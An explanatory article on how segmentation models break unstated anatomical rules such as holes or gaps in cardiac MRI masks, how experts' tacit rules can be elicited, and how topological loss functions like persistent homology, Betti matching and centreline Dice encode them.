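# Anatomical Plausibility and Other Unstated Medical Rules: How AI Systems Learn, Keep and Break Them

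## What an unstated medical rule is, and why models break it

An unstated medical rule, or implicit constraint, is a limit that experts follow in practice but have not written down. Cardiologists do not draw a left ventricle with a gap in the middle, though their protocol may never mention gaps. Programs that learn to outline hearts from their drawings make this kind of mistake fairly often. Similar rules limit how fast a doctor raises a drug dose and which radiotherapy plans an oncologist will approve.

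### A slice through the heart

A short-axis MRI shows the heart as a stack of parallel crosswise slices, from the valves at the base to the tip, or apex. A slice from the middle of the stack shows three parts. The left ventricle, the chamber that pumps blood to the body, appears as a bright disc inside a ring of muscle, the myocardium. The right ventricle, which pumps blood to the lungs, sits against the outside of the ring, usually as a crescent. Doctors use outlines of these parts to calculate measurements of the heart. *Standardized image interpretation and post processing in cardiovascular magnetic resonance*, a standard from the field's professional society, lists the left ventricle's volumes, muscle mass and ejection fraction (the share of its blood that it pushes out at each beat) among these measurements.

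Segmentation means labelling each pixel of the image with the structure it belongs to. The result is a mask, a map in which 0 might stand for background, 1 for the right ventricle's cavity, 2 for muscle and 3 for the left ventricle's cavity. The expert's own mask goes by the name of ground truth, and developers use it both to train a model and to score it. The usual score is Dice, which measures overlap from 0 to 1:

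Dice = 2 × |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

Here A is the set of pixels the expert assigned to a structure, and B is the set the model assigned to it.

Suppose the expert marks 1,000 pixels as left ventricle, and the model marks 990 of them but labels the other ten, in the middle, as background. The shared area is 990 pixels, so Dice is 1,980/1,990, or about 0.995. The score is excellent even though no heart has such a hole. If the ten missing pixels lay along the rim instead, the score would be the same and nobody would object, because two cardiologists differ by much more than that. In *Deep Learning Techniques for Automatic MRI Cardiac Multi-structures Segmentation and Diagnosis*, Bernard, Lalande and colleagues (2018) had two experts independently relabel the same 50 patients. Their left-ventricle masks agreed with a Dice of 0.950 to 0.956 when the heart was fullest, so the hole lowers the score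 by about a tenth as much as ordinary disagreement between experts does.

*Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2023) collects the known pitfalls of such scores from 62 experts. One is that two masks with very different boundaries can have exactly the same Dice. *FCSN* (2022) draws three attempts at a star-shaped target, all with a Dice of 0.9. One is a slightly small star, one has the wrong shape, and one has the wrong topology, meaning the wrong number of pieces or holes.

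Switching to another standard score helps only sometimes. The Hausdorff distance is the largest distance from any point in either mask to the nearest point in the other. It easily separates the three stars, but its value for the ten-pixel hole depends on whether it is measured between areas or between surfaces. If it is measured between areas, as in *FCSN*, the worst point is the centre of the hole, about two pixels from the nearest pixel that the model labelled. If it is measured between surfaces, as Bernard and colleagues do, the rim of the hole counts as surface and lies some 16 pixels from the edge that the expert drew. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) warns that boundary scores are commonly insensitive to holes.

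### The ACDC collection and its impossible hearts

Much of the evidence comes from one public collection, the Automatic Cardiac Diagnosis Challenge (ACDC). *Databases*, a page from CREATIS, the Lyon laboratory that hosts ACDC, describes 150 patients from the University Hospital of Dijon in five groups of 30: normal hearts, previous heart attacks, dilated left ventricles, thickened muscle and abnormal right ventricles. Bernard and colleagues, who built the collection, released data and masks for 100 patients for training and kept the masks of the other 50 private for testing. Each patient has masks of the heart at its fullest (end-diastole) and its emptiest (end-systole).

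A rule that holds throughout ACDC may not hold for other hearts, because the collection is narrower than its five groups suggest. It comes from one hospital and two scanners. The organisers left out patients with ambiguous measurements and wrote that congenital heart disease would need a separate study.

Ten teams entered the segmentation contest in 2017. Measured by Dice, the winning entry agreed with the ground truth about as closely as the experts agreed with each other. But one of the experts inspected its masks and found that 41 of the 50 test patients had at least one slice with an anatomically impossible result, such as a right ventricle detached from the muscle or a left ventricle open to the background. The affected patients had 1.6 such slices on average, mostly near the valves or the apex.

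Painchaud, Skandarani and colleagues (2020), in *Cardiac Segmentation with Strong Anatomical Guarantees*, automated this kind of inspection. They wrote down 16 rules for the short-axis view: no holes in any of the three parts, no gaps between neighbours, each part in one piece, the right ventricle attached to the muscle, the left ventricle touching neither the right ventricle nor the background, no sharp dents, and limits on how far the left ventricle and its ring may depart from a circle. For each of 11 methods, they counted how many of 1,076 test slices broke at least one rule. The 2017 winner had the highest average Dice, 0.926, but it produced 128 invalid slices, more than twice as many as two other entries with Dice of 0.913 and 0.915, which had 55 each.

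(The expert's eye had found roughly 66 bad slices in the winner's masks, about half the program's count. The rules on dents and roundness may account for some of the gap. Either way, a written list of rules and an expert's sense of the impossible need not pick out the same masks.)

Models make anatomical errors even on slices from the middle of the heart, not just on the awkward slices at its two ends. In *A persistent homology-based topological loss for CNN-based multi-class segmentation of CMR*, Byrne, Clough and colleagues (2021) trained a U-Net, the standard network for this work, using only slices from the middle of the ventricle, where the ring is complete. About 15% of its masks still had the wrong number of pieces or holes, although its overlap scores were in line with the best of the time. Later networks have the same problem. In *CNVAE*, Jiang, Le Folgoc and Angelini (2026) found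 that 16 to 35% of the masks from four ordinary models broke a rule.

The 2018 paper said a new metric was needed before anyone could claim expert accuracy. The challenge's last ranking, CREATIS's *Leaderboard (ACDC - Test results)* (2022), still has no column for anatomically impossible shapes, only columns for Dice, Hausdorff distance, volumes, muscle mass and ejection fraction.

### Why ordinary training leaves the rule out

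Training adjusts a network to make one number, the loss, as small as possible. According to *ContextLoss* (2025), the two most common losses in segmentation are cross-entropy and a version of Dice, and both work pixel by pixel. Cross-entropy is the simpler to write down:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ

N is the number of pixels, and pᵢ is the probability the network gave to the correct label at pixel i. Each pixel contributes one term, which doesn't include the probabilities at neighbouring pixels. Ten bad pixels that form a hole therefore add exactly as much to the loss as ten equally bad pixels scattered along the rim. In a slice of 256 by 256 pixels, they account for only ten of 65,536 terms, so training pushes the network only slightly to correct them, and no harder because they form a hole.

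The network itself reads each pixel together with its surroundings, and in practice it learns that ventricles are usually solid, which is why most of its masks are fine. It tends to fail where the image is blurred or ambiguous. In those places, a cardiologist would rely on knowing what hearts look like. The network outputs a probability for every label at every pixel, and the usual final step gives each pixel its most probable label separately. If the left ventricle gets 55% across most of a blurred patch and 45% at a few pixels inside it, that step leaves a hole in the ventricle. Choosing labels this way can produce an impossible heart even if every reading of the patch reflected in the probabilities is a possible one.

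The training data do not make up for this. Experts almost never draw anatomically impossible hearts, so the dataset contains almost no violations, and certainly none labelled "wrong". A network trained only on correct masks cannot distinguish anatomical rules from incidental patterns in the data. For example, every left ventricle in the dataset is free of holes, which is an anatomical rule, and every one comes from Dijon, which only reflects where the data were collected.

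Which anatomical rules experts follow, and how precisely, depends on the task, so "practically never" does not hold for every dataset. Painchaud and colleagues assumed that the experts' masks had no anatomical errors. This is nearly true of ACDC, where Jiang and colleagues checked the ground truth against nine such rules and 99.7% of it passed. But Byrne and colleagues also examined a different collection, of 3D whole hearts, and none of its expert masks met their description of how the chambers connect. Nobody had asked the experts to meet it. The collection's makers cared about overlap and surface distance, and a few stray pixels joining the left heart to the right made no difference to either.

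CREATIS's *Evaluation procedure* gives the ACDC annotation rules: cover both ventricles as fully as the data allow, count the papillary muscles (small columns of muscle that project into the chamber) as part of the left cavity, do not fill in missing muscle at the base, and leave the outflow tract out of the right ventricle. Each rule settles a point on which competent cardiologists might differ. "The ventricle has no holes" is not on the list, presumably because no cardiologist needs to be told. If so, the most reliable rules are the most likely to go unrecorded. Experts also have tacit knowledge, which they can use but cannot fully put into words.

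### Anatomical, physiological and clinical rules

Some unstated rules are more reliable than others. Anatomical rules concern what bodies can look like, and they are the strongest. For example, a ring of muscle surrounds the left ventricle in both sick and healthy patients. Physiological rules concern how a body works and what it can tolerate. Bernard and colleagues relied on one when their annotators had trouble telling the right ventricle from the neighbouring atrium. The ventricle contracts, so its area must be larger when the heart is full than when it has emptied. Another physiological rule is that a patient cannot safely take ten times the dose an hour later, though the safe limit varies with the patient and the drug. Clinical rules concern what a competent clinician would accept, and they are the weakest because they differ between hospitals and change over the years. An oncologist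 may refuse a radiotherapy plan that meets every written guideline. The ACDC organisers give a milder example. They say that a diagnosis has to come with its physiological reasons, so hospitals could not use a black box as it stands, however accurate it is.

Part of what looks like a law of anatomy is a labelling convention, and it applies only to some slices. Suppose the model labels the ten pixels in the hole as muscle instead of background. Under the ACDC protocol that is an error, but in a hospital that counts papillary muscles as muscle, those pixels could correctly mark a papillary muscle. *Reference ranges (“normal values”) for cardiovascular magnetic resonance (CMR)* (2020) reports that the field has no uniform convention on this. The rule that muscle forms a closed ring also has exceptions. At the base of the heart the muscle gives way to valves, and *Impact of the papillary muscles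 on cardiac magnetic resonance image analysis* accepted a slice there if muscle surrounded more than 180 degrees of the cavity.

### Limits, penalties and the difference between plausible and correct

A goal is something to have more of, such as overlap with the expert. A constraint is a condition that an output either meets or fails. Developers can impose one in two ways. A hard constraint is a limit that no output may break. A soft constraint only puts a price on breaking it, typically by adding a term to the loss:

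total loss = ordinary loss + λ × violation

The weight λ sets the size of the penalty. If a violation lowers the ordinary loss by more than the penalty it adds, training will favour the violation. Painchaud and colleagues observed that earlier heart-segmentation methods used only soft constraints. Their version of one such network, whose loss penalises departures from learned heart shapes, still produced 139 invalid slices out of 1,076.

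Hard constraints can be very simple. *MedSAM2-Anatomy* (2026), a method for outlining bones and muscles, rejects one side of a paired structure if its volume is under 15% of the other side's. Together with a step that merges several predictions, this guard cut the standard deviation of the Dice scores from 0.118 to 0.077. A few gross failures had caused much of the spread, and the guard left 27 of the 30 structures it checked unchanged. But it would also reject a correct outline from a patient who had lost most of one muscle. A soft constraint lets strong evidence in the image override the rule, which is a reason to prefer one wherever a rule has exceptions.

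A mask can obey the rules and still be wrong. It is plausible if some heart could look like that, and correct if it matches this patient's heart. The 16 rules check the mask without the scan, so the same valid mask would pass for every patient. Repairing a mask can cause a subtler version of this problem. One of the models that Jiang and colleagues built redraws a faulty mask as a valid one without access to the MRI, and they show cases in which the redrawn heart is anatomically sound but does not match the expert's mask. Conversely, the mask with the ten-pixel hole is almost entirely correct but anatomically impossible. A developer therefore has to measure both plausibility and correctness.

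### Why medicine is a useful place to study this

Teaching a machine the rules that people follow without stating them is a general problem, and in most settings it is hard even to count the failures, because no program can reliably detect, say, a tactless letter. A few lines of ordinary image processing can detect a hole in a ventricle, however, so researchers can measure how often a model breaks the rule and whether a remedy works.

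Medicine also keeps records of experts' work, such as masks, approved treatment plans and hourly charts of the doses given. The experts respected certain limits when they produced these records, so one can try to infer those limits from them.

The errors also matter, though not equally. Byrne and colleagues concede that small topological faults may do no harm to some measurements. The ten-pixel hole, for example, changes the ventricle's area in that slice by 1%. But doctors also use these masks to build three-dimensional views of the heart when they plan a structural intervention, and for that purpose a false opening between two chambers is a serious mistake at any size.

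## Getting unstated rules from experts

Asking experts is the simplest way to find out which rules they follow, but they may not be able to say. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) gave the classic statement of this problem in *Tacit Knowing*: "There are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist knows how to stay upright but usually can't say how, and may even believe a wrong explanation. Polanyi argued that people can describe what they attend to much better than what they rely on, and that a cyclist attends to the ride while relying on the many small movements that make it up. He thought medical diagnosis worked the same way. A textbook lists the symptoms of a disease, but the list doesn't help students until they have learned to apply it at the bedside.

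### Interviews and the first expert systems

In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers began to build expert systems, programs that reason from a specialist's knowledge. One of them, MYCIN, dealt with infectious diseases. Its builders wrote in *Knowledge Engineering* that getting specialist knowledge into the program had been the obvious bottleneck since DENDRAL, an earlier system for chemistry.

An interviewer asks a specialist what they would conclude and from what evidence, and the answers become if–then rules. In an example from 1974, if a rod-shaped bacterium is gram-negative (the result of a standard stain), lives without oxygen, came from the patient's blood and probably entered through the gut, then it is probably a *Bacteroides*. The user rates the certainty of this conclusion at 9 out of 10.

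Writing a rule down was quicker than testing it. The programmer reran old cases to see whether the new rule had spoiled any of them. If it had, the programmer went back to the specialist; if not, the specialist tried new cases until something failed. MYCIN's builders regarded the slowness of this process as one of the key problems in building an expert system. They had also wrongly assumed that a specialist could write each rule without looking at the others. Specialists found it hard to assign a certainty to a rule by itself, and some did better when they could see similar rules and judge which evidence was stronger.

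The hardest stage came before any rules existed, when the specialist had to decide which concepts were relevant. The builders suspected that the vocabulary specialists use with novices is too limited for expert-level problem solving. If so, an interviewer will miss whatever the two of them have no words for, as well as whatever the specialist doesn't think to mention.

### How much surgeons leave out

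Cognitive task analysis uses structured questions about a particular task, often one the expert has just performed, to try to recover what a plain interview misses. *A competency framework for colonoscopy training derived from cognitive task analysis techniques* lists the usual ways of collecting material: watching experts work, having them think aloud, prompting their memory with probing questions, and going back over critical incidents. European and American surgical societies recommend a version in their *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools*. Interviewers go through an operation step by step, asking surgeons about errors they have made or seen and about common reasons for operating again. These questions are well suited to finding unstated rules, because a surgeon who explains what went wrong is also describing a rule that someone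 broke.

Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, measured how much the questioning adds. They filmed three colorectal surgeons teaching a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. All three had a reputation as outstanding teachers, and the researchers told them to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. Each surgeon then described the procedure again from memory, and finally answered probing questions from an interviewer who had reviewed the film. From these interviews the researchers compiled a list of 26 essential steps and another of the decisions to be made along the way. (The abstract and appendix have 16 decisions, the methods section 14.)

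While teaching, the most thorough surgeon explained how to do only 50% of the steps, and the other two explained 30% and 26%. They mentioned 43%, 25% and 38% of the decisions. A single analyst drew up the lists of steps and decisions from interviews with the same surgeons, and the researchers could find no accepted outside list to check them against. The percentages therefore compare what the surgeons said while teaching with what they said under questioning, and don't measure how much of the whole skill either account covers.

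*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports a similar test with a cricothyrotomy, an emergency opening of the airway through the front of the neck. Three experts taught the procedure on film, and three more surgeons gave interviews to help establish a reference list of 46 items. The teachers left out 51% of the actions, 71% of the relevant clinical knowledge and 73% of the decisions. The average expert described 20 of the 46 items unprompted and 31 with prompting. Even with prompting, then, the average expert missed a third of the list, so one expert is not enough.

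Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, reported a more encouraging result. They asked ten trauma surgeons how to insert a femoral artery shunt, a temporary tube that carries blood past an injury in the thigh. Four described the procedure from memory, five had instruments and visual aids in front of them, and one, chosen at random, went through cognitive task analysis, a structured interview. The surgeons working from memory omitted nearly 70% of the necessary decisions, while the account from the structured interview was about 70% more complete and accurate than the others. Because only one surgeon was interviewed this way, it's hard to know how much of the gain came from the method rather than the surgeon.

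The method takes a lot of work. Sullivan and colleagues spent about 30 hours analyzing one procedure, and the surgical societies' version typically requires more than 15 experts and three to six months. Larger studies are possible. In *Adapting Cognitive Task Analysis Methods for Use in a Large Sample Simulation*, Militello, Salwei and colleagues adapted the interviews for 102 anesthesiologists who had worked through simulated emergencies.

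A complete list may still lack the rule that a program needs. Many entries on the colonoscopy lists are things any surgeon could state if reminded, such as obtaining consent and checking the equipment. But one of the decisions listed is to "determine how much you can push without causing harm". That limit is a clear example of an implicit constraint, and the checklist includes no description of where it lies.

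### Formal vocabularies of anatomy

Experts can also write down general facts about the body instead of describing their own work. The result is an ontology, a vocabulary that records, in a form a program can read, how its terms are related. *Biomedical Ontologies to Guide AI Development in Radiology* (Filice and Kahn, 2021) surveys the main ones. The Foundational Model of Anatomy has 104,721 entries. RadLex, a lexicon for radiology, borrows from it and records what each structure is part of, where muscles begin and end, and which nerves supply them. Some ontologies also record which structures lie next to each other, and a developer could use this information to check a mask automatically.

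Someone has to translate an expert's rule into the labels a dataset uses, and it is easy to get this wrong. An anatomist counts the muscular wall as part of the left ventricle, so the left ventricle lies next to the right one. But in the ACDC heart masks, the left-ventricle label covers only the cavity, so it is an error if that label touches the right ventricle's.

Relations of this kind also leave out quantities and likelihoods. They can place the myocardium around the cavity, but they can't express how far from circular the ring may be, which is one of Painchaud and colleagues' 16 heart rules. The Radiology Gamuts Ontology, which links diseases to their appearance on scans, lists 48 conditions that may thicken the folds of the stomach. An experienced radiologist would have a view on which to suspect first, but the "may cause" relation doesn't include this ranking.

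Ontologies also have gaps. Filice and Kahn report that only a minority of RadLex terms have a definition and that there are few links between vocabularies. They add that many ontologies depend on volunteers, which makes them hard to keep up to date.

### Showing experts a wrong answer

People often find it easier to object to a mistake than to state the rule it breaks. MYCIN's builders used this in TEIRESIAS, a program that helped a specialist trace a wrong conclusion back to the faulty rule. They found that working on a specific case effectively focused the specialist's attention, although the infectious-disease experts never used the whole program routinely.

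*Ripple down rules* describes PEIRS, a system that wrote interpretations of laboratory results and was built almost entirely from corrections. Whenever an interpretation was wrong, a pathologist corrected it and added a rule that applied only in the context where the mistake had arisen. The reasoning is that an expert who offers a rule is justifying a conclusion about a particular case, so a program should apply the rule only to similar cases. Building the system became a minor daily task for the pathologist and required no long interviews beforehand.

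The same approach works on images. A cardiologist would probably not have thought to forbid a detached right ventricle before a program in the ACDC contest drew one.

But experts' corrections reveal only the rules that the current program breaks. If it never draws a heart with two left ventricles, nobody will write a rule against that, and a later program may draw one. An expert can also be sure that an output is wrong without being able to say why.

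### Preferences in discharge summaries

All these methods take experts' time. Doctors also record judgements during their ordinary work, and Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) tried to learn from those records in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, and they adjust both as the patient changes. A program that learns to do this needs a reward, a number it learns to maximize. The usual reward is based on survival, but then a patient who recovers quickly and one who barely survives count as equal successes.

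Tan and colleagues had a language model read each patient's discharge summary, the hospital's account of the whole stay, and score the course of the illness from 1 to 5. A 5 meant a good recovery and a 3 meant survival with severe unresolved complications. Patients who died got a 2 if the decline was long and largely irreversible, and a 1 if it was rapid and possibly avoidable. The model also rated how relevant each summary was to sepsis care. Three clinicians independently scored 150 of the summaries. Agreement was 0.910 between the model and the clinicians and 0.917 among the clinicians, on a measure where 1 is perfect.

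The scores then became preferences between pairs of patients. If patient A scored higher than patient B, a second network had to learn rewards that made A's course the more likely choice under this formula:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

R_A is the sum of the rewards for each four-hour step of A's treatment. Totals of 3 and 1, for example, give a probability of 0.88. Training gave more weight to pairs whose scores were far apart and whose summaries were both relevant to sepsis. The method thus turns a single judgement on a whole stay into a reward for each dose in each state of the patient.

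The researchers used records from 25,370 intensive-care stays to train a policy to choose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor dose. They then measured how far clinicians' doses had departed from the policy's, and whether patients did worse when the gap was larger. No patient was treated using the policy. Each additional standard deviation of disagreement was associated with 0.84 fewer days alive and off organ support in the first week, a stronger link than for policies trained on the usual rewards. Patients whose doses were closer to the policy's also tended to recover from shock faster. The link with deaths was no stronger than for a policy trained on survival alone; for both policies, the odds of dying rose about 1.6-fold per standard deviation of disagreement. The pattern held, more weakly, in 4,404 patients from Amsterdam.

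Tan and colleagues point out that these results are associations. The results may make the policy look better than it is. The policy mostly recommends low or moderate doses, so clinicians depart from it furthest when they give high doses, which they tend to do when patients are getting worse. The analysis adjusts for how ill patients were at the start but not for how they deteriorated later.

It's also unclear how much unstated knowledge the method extracted. The researchers wrote the five-point scale, so the order of outcomes was explicit from the beginning, and the summaries supplied each patient's place on it. The program learned a preference, which can at most discourage a tenfold dose without ruling it out. An account of a patient's whole stay is also unlikely to explain why a doctor held back a particular dose.

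### Would enough questioning be enough?

*An embodied cognition based model of medical experts' tacit knowledge* (Zhou, Chang and colleagues, 2026) draws on a distinction between weak tacit knowledge, which people could put into words but usually don't, and strong tacit knowledge, which they can't. If unstated medical rules are mostly of the weak kind, we can get them from experts with enough patience and money.

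The surgical studies support this up to a point. Cricothyrotomy experts gave an average of 11 more items when prompted. Sullivan and colleagues also cite two randomised trials in which trainees learned better from a curriculum based on cognitive task analysis, so the knowledge that questioning brings out is useful. "The ventricle has no holes" is also weak tacit knowledge, since any cardiologist would agree with it at once. Even Polanyi accepted that studies of movement can identify some parts of a skill, and that people make their knowledge less tacit when they attend to its details.

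His best evidence for the other view is an experiment in which psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon began to anticipate the shock when those syllables appeared, but they named the wrong syllables when asked which ones came before it. An interviewer who pressed them further would only have collected more false rules. Polanyi argued that people also recognise faces, and doctors recognise diseases, from details they can't specify. The British police of his day had a file of 550 facial features from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but the result was still only one clue among others. Zhou and colleagues hold that surgeons who repair a weakened brain artery from the inside can't fully put into words the judgement they use to choose coils and position the catheter, though they don't measure how much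 of it surgeons can explain.

The omission studies can't settle whether experts know things that no one can put into words. Experts missed a third of the cricothyrotomy list even under questioning, but somebody had put every item on that list into words. Knowledge that no surgeon could express would never have reached the list, so the studies would not have counted it as missing.

Whether questioning experts is enough probably depends on the rule. Questioning should be enough for rules about holes and detached pieces, which someone unfamiliar with hearts could apply from a written description. It is much less promising for how hard to push a colonoscope or what makes a blurred patch of an MRI look like muscle, which a program will probably have to learn from examples.

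The rule behind such a judgement can still be simple. In the shock experiment, it was a short list of syllables. The subjects couldn't recite the list, but anyone with a record of when they braced themselves could have worked it out.

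## Writing anatomical rules into the training loss

The rule that muscle surrounds the left ventricle takes one sentence to write down, and no cardiologist would dispute it for a slice through the middle of the heart. But a segmentation network learns from its loss, not from sentences. The most direct way to teach it the rule is a soft constraint, a penalty with a weight λ added to the ordinary loss:

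total loss = overlap loss + λ × rule penalty

El Jurdi, Petitjean and colleagues (2020), in *High-level Prior-based Loss Functions for Medical Image Segmentation*, reviewed eleven methods of this kind. They cover the size and shape of organs, the number of pieces and holes, and which parts may touch. The attraction is that developers can add a penalty to almost any network without redesigning it. (A related approach penalises departures from a range of shapes that a second network has learned from expert masks, so nobody has to write the rule at all.)

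### Why a penalty needs a slope

At each training step, the program calculates how a slight change to each of the network's internal numbers would affect the loss, then moves each number slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This works only if the loss is differentiable, which roughly means that a small change in the output produces a small, measurable change in the loss.

A count of gaps isn't differentiable. Suppose the network gives a pixel in a gap a 30% chance of being muscle. Raising that to 31% doesn't change the count, because the gap closes only when the probability passes 50%. Below that threshold, the count provides no signal for raising the probability. A penalty therefore has to replace the yes-or-no rule with a quantity that shrinks gradually as the output comes closer to obeying the rule.

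Size is the easiest case. One penalty that El Jurdi and colleagues describe estimates an organ's area, A, by adding up the probabilities of all the pixels. It then compares A with a smallest allowed area a and a largest allowed area b:

penalty = (A − a)² if A is below a

penalty = 0 if A is between a and b

penalty = (A − b)² if A is above b

If a ventricle may cover 800 to 1,200 pixels and the predicted pixel probabilities add up to 700, the penalty is the square of the shortfall, or 10,000. At 790 the penalty is 100, and between 800 and 1,200 it is zero. The calculation needs the two limits but no expert mask, so developers can also use it on scans that nobody has fully outlined.

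This penalty pushes every pixel equally, so it changes the ventricle's size without regard to where pixels are added or removed. The sum of the probabilities can also differ from the number of pixels in the final mask. If 2,000 pixels each have a probability of 0.45, the estimated area is 900 pixels, which is within the limits, but the final mask contains none of them because background is more likely at each one.

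El Jurdi, Petitjean and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Prior-based Losses on Segmentation Performance*, tested the size penalty and three others on eight datasets, adding each in turn to an ordinary Dice loss. The size penalty raised the Dice score from 0.848 to 0.887 for colon cancers and from 0.746 to 0.781 for small lesions in the brain's white matter. But on the ACDC hearts, it cut the score for the right ventricle from 0.808 to 0.410. The three training runs differed so much that at least one must have failed badly. The average error in the number of separate pieces still fell from 0.18 to 0.11, which would have looked like an improvement to anyone checking only that count.

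The researchers think this penalty makes a network learn an organ's average size, and so does harm where sizes vary widely. The right ventricle's size varies a lot from slice to slice, but size variation can't be the whole explanation, because the white-matter lesions varied even more relative to their average size. The researchers also concluded that none of the penalties added much on ACDC, where the ordinary loss already scored well. But the benchmark counted pieces and not holes, so it couldn't show whether any penalty closed gaps in the muscle.

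Penalties can also discourage contact between parts that shouldn't touch. In the ACDC labels, the left ventricle's cavity must not border the right ventricle's. To calculate the penalty, the program takes every pair of neighbouring pixels, multiplies the probability that one is left ventricle by the probability that the other is right ventricle, and adds up the products. Neighbours with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 contribute 0.30, and the product is close to zero if either probability is. According to El Jurdi and colleagues, Dice hardly changed in the study that introduced this penalty, but the distance errors fell considerably. They note that the method assumes the same connections between organs in every patient.

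### Counting pieces and holes

Rules about gaps and holes need a different kind of number, the Betti number, which counts features of a mask. The zeroth Betti number counts separate pieces, and the first, in two dimensions, counts holes. A complete ring of heart muscle has one piece and one hole, which is the ventricle's cavity.

Suppose the expert's ring contains 1,100 pixels and is eight pixels thick. The model reproduces it exactly, except for a gap one pixel wide straight through the wall. The model has missed eight pixels, so Dice is 2 × 1,092 / (1,092 + 1,100), or 0.996. But the ring no longer encloses anything, so the number of holes has dropped from one to zero, though the ring is still one piece. The Betti error is the absolute difference between the model's count and the expert's, which here is 0 for pieces and 1 for holes.

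### Persistent homology, step by step

Betti numbers are whole numbers, so they have no slope either. In *Explicit topological priors for deep-learning based image segmentation using persistent homology* (2019), Clough, Oksuz and colleagues avoided this problem by using persistent homology, which counts features at every possible threshold instead of just one. They developed the approach further in *A Topological Loss Function for Deep-Learning based Image Segmentation using Persistent Homology* (2019).

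Suppose a network gives most of the muscle ring a probability of 0.9, but only 0.4 at the weakest point of a blurred gap. It gives the cavity 0.1, the background 0.05, and a stray blob away from the heart 0.6. The usual cut-off of 0.5 produces an open ring and a blob.

As the threshold drops from 1 to 0, each level keeps the pixels whose probability is at least that high. At 0.9 the broken ring appears as one piece. At 0.6 the blob appears as a second piece. At 0.4 the gap closes and the ring encloses a hole, which vanishes at 0.1 when the cavity fills in. At 0.05 the background fills in and the blob merges with everything else. A feature's persistence is the difference between the thresholds at which it appears and vanishes.

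The developer states how many pieces and holes there should be, here one of each. For each kind, the program treats the most persistent features as the wanted ones, up to the stated number, and the rest as errors:

penalty = sum of (1 − persistence²) over wanted features + sum of persistence² over the others

| Feature | Appears | Vanishes | Persistence | Wanted | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
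| Ring, as a piece | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | yes | 0.19 |
| Stray blob | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.55 | no | 0.30 |
| Hole inside the ring | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | yes | 0.91 |

Each level at which a feature appears or vanishes is the probability of one particular pixel, which gives the penalty a slope. For example, raising the weakest pixel in the gap from 0.4 to 0.5 cuts the hole's penalty from 0.91 to 0.84. Training therefore raises that pixel's probability, and the ring closes once the pixel is more likely muscle than not.

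Like the size penalty, this method doesn't need an expert mask, so unlabelled scans can contribute to training. Clough and colleagues reported better Dice scores and topology for heart muscle in scans from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, and for the placenta in 3D ultrasound. The benefit was greatest on hard tasks. They also gave a network the same ambiguous handwritten digit with different target counts, and it cleaned the digit up into different shapes. The stated rule can therefore determine the network's output when the image is unclear.

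Some rules for a heart mask concern several labels jointly. For instance, muscle and cavity together should form a solid disc, with no crack between them. In *A persistent homology-based topological loss function for multi-class CNN segmentation*, Byrne, Clough and colleagues (2020) therefore set target counts for every label and every pair of labels. This removed all the topological errors from a subset of 150 ACDC examples without reducing overlap. In a larger follow-up study, Byrne and colleagues used the penalty in a post-processing step and also found statistically significant improvements.

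### The right counts in the wrong place

A penalty on counts alone can reward the wrong correction. Training can reduce the stray blob's penalty just as fast by filling in the background between the blob and the ring as by fading out the blob. Both leave one piece, but filling in the background adds a false bridge to the segmented heart.

The penalty can also keep the wrong hole. Suppose the ring has a pinhole in its muscle wall as well as the blurred gap, and the probability drops from 0.9 to 0.2 at the pinhole. The pinhole then has a persistence of 0.7, while the true cavity has only 0.3. Because the penalty rewards only the most persistent hole, training will deepen the pinhole and leave the gap in the ring open. The finished mask has one piece and one hole, so its Betti error is zero.

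Betti matching prevents this by comparing the output with the expert's mask and requiring features to agree in place as well as number. *Efficient Betti Matching Enables Topology-Aware 3D Segmentation via Persistent Homology* (2024) explains how the method uses a third image, which in effect combines the output and the mask by counting a pixel as muscle if it is muscle in either. Two holes match only if they correspond to the same hole in this combined image. The expert's muscle covers the pinhole there, so the pinhole has no match and gets a penalty. The cavity remains a hole, so the predicted cavity matches the expert's.

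The method adds computing time because it needs persistence calculations for the output, the expert's mask and the combined image, plus two more to link them. On 3D scans, these can take seconds for every training patch. Berger, Fontana and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Cubical Complexes for Efficient Topology-Preservation in Image Data*, made them up to 100 times faster by leaving out regions confidently classified as background. Training on 3D scans then took only 5 to 15% longer than with the ordinary loss.

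On heart muscle in ACDC, their version cut the average number of unmatched features from 0.241 to 0.109, while Dice stayed at 0.89. It also reduced these errors on five other datasets, including a fivefold reduction on lung airways. But the researchers scored the networks mainly by Betti-matching error, which is very close to what their penalty trains a network to reduce. Three other measures showed no meaningful difference between methods. The researchers argue that those measures mix topology with things like region size. That objection is fair, but setting those measures aside leaves the case for the penalty resting largely on one score.

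### Centreline Dice

Blood vessels raise a different problem, because nobody can say in advance how many branches a patient's vessels should have. What matters is that the model doesn't miss or break a branch. Shit, Paetzold and colleagues (2020), in *clDice*, proposed comparing centrelines, the thin skeletons that remain after a program has pared each vessel down to its middle. Write V for a mask and S for its centreline, with P for the prediction and L for the expert's label:

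precision = |S_P ∩ V_L| / |S_P|

sensitivity = |S_L ∩ V_P| / |S_L|

centreline Dice = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

Precision is the share of the predicted centreline that lies inside the expert's vessels, and sensitivity is the share of the expert's centreline that lies inside the predicted vessels. A vessel might be 100 pixels long and 20 wide, with a side branch 50 pixels long and one pixel wide. A model that misses only the branch misses 50 of the 2,050 pixels and still has a Dice of 0.988. But it misses a third of the centreline, so its centreline Dice is 0.80.

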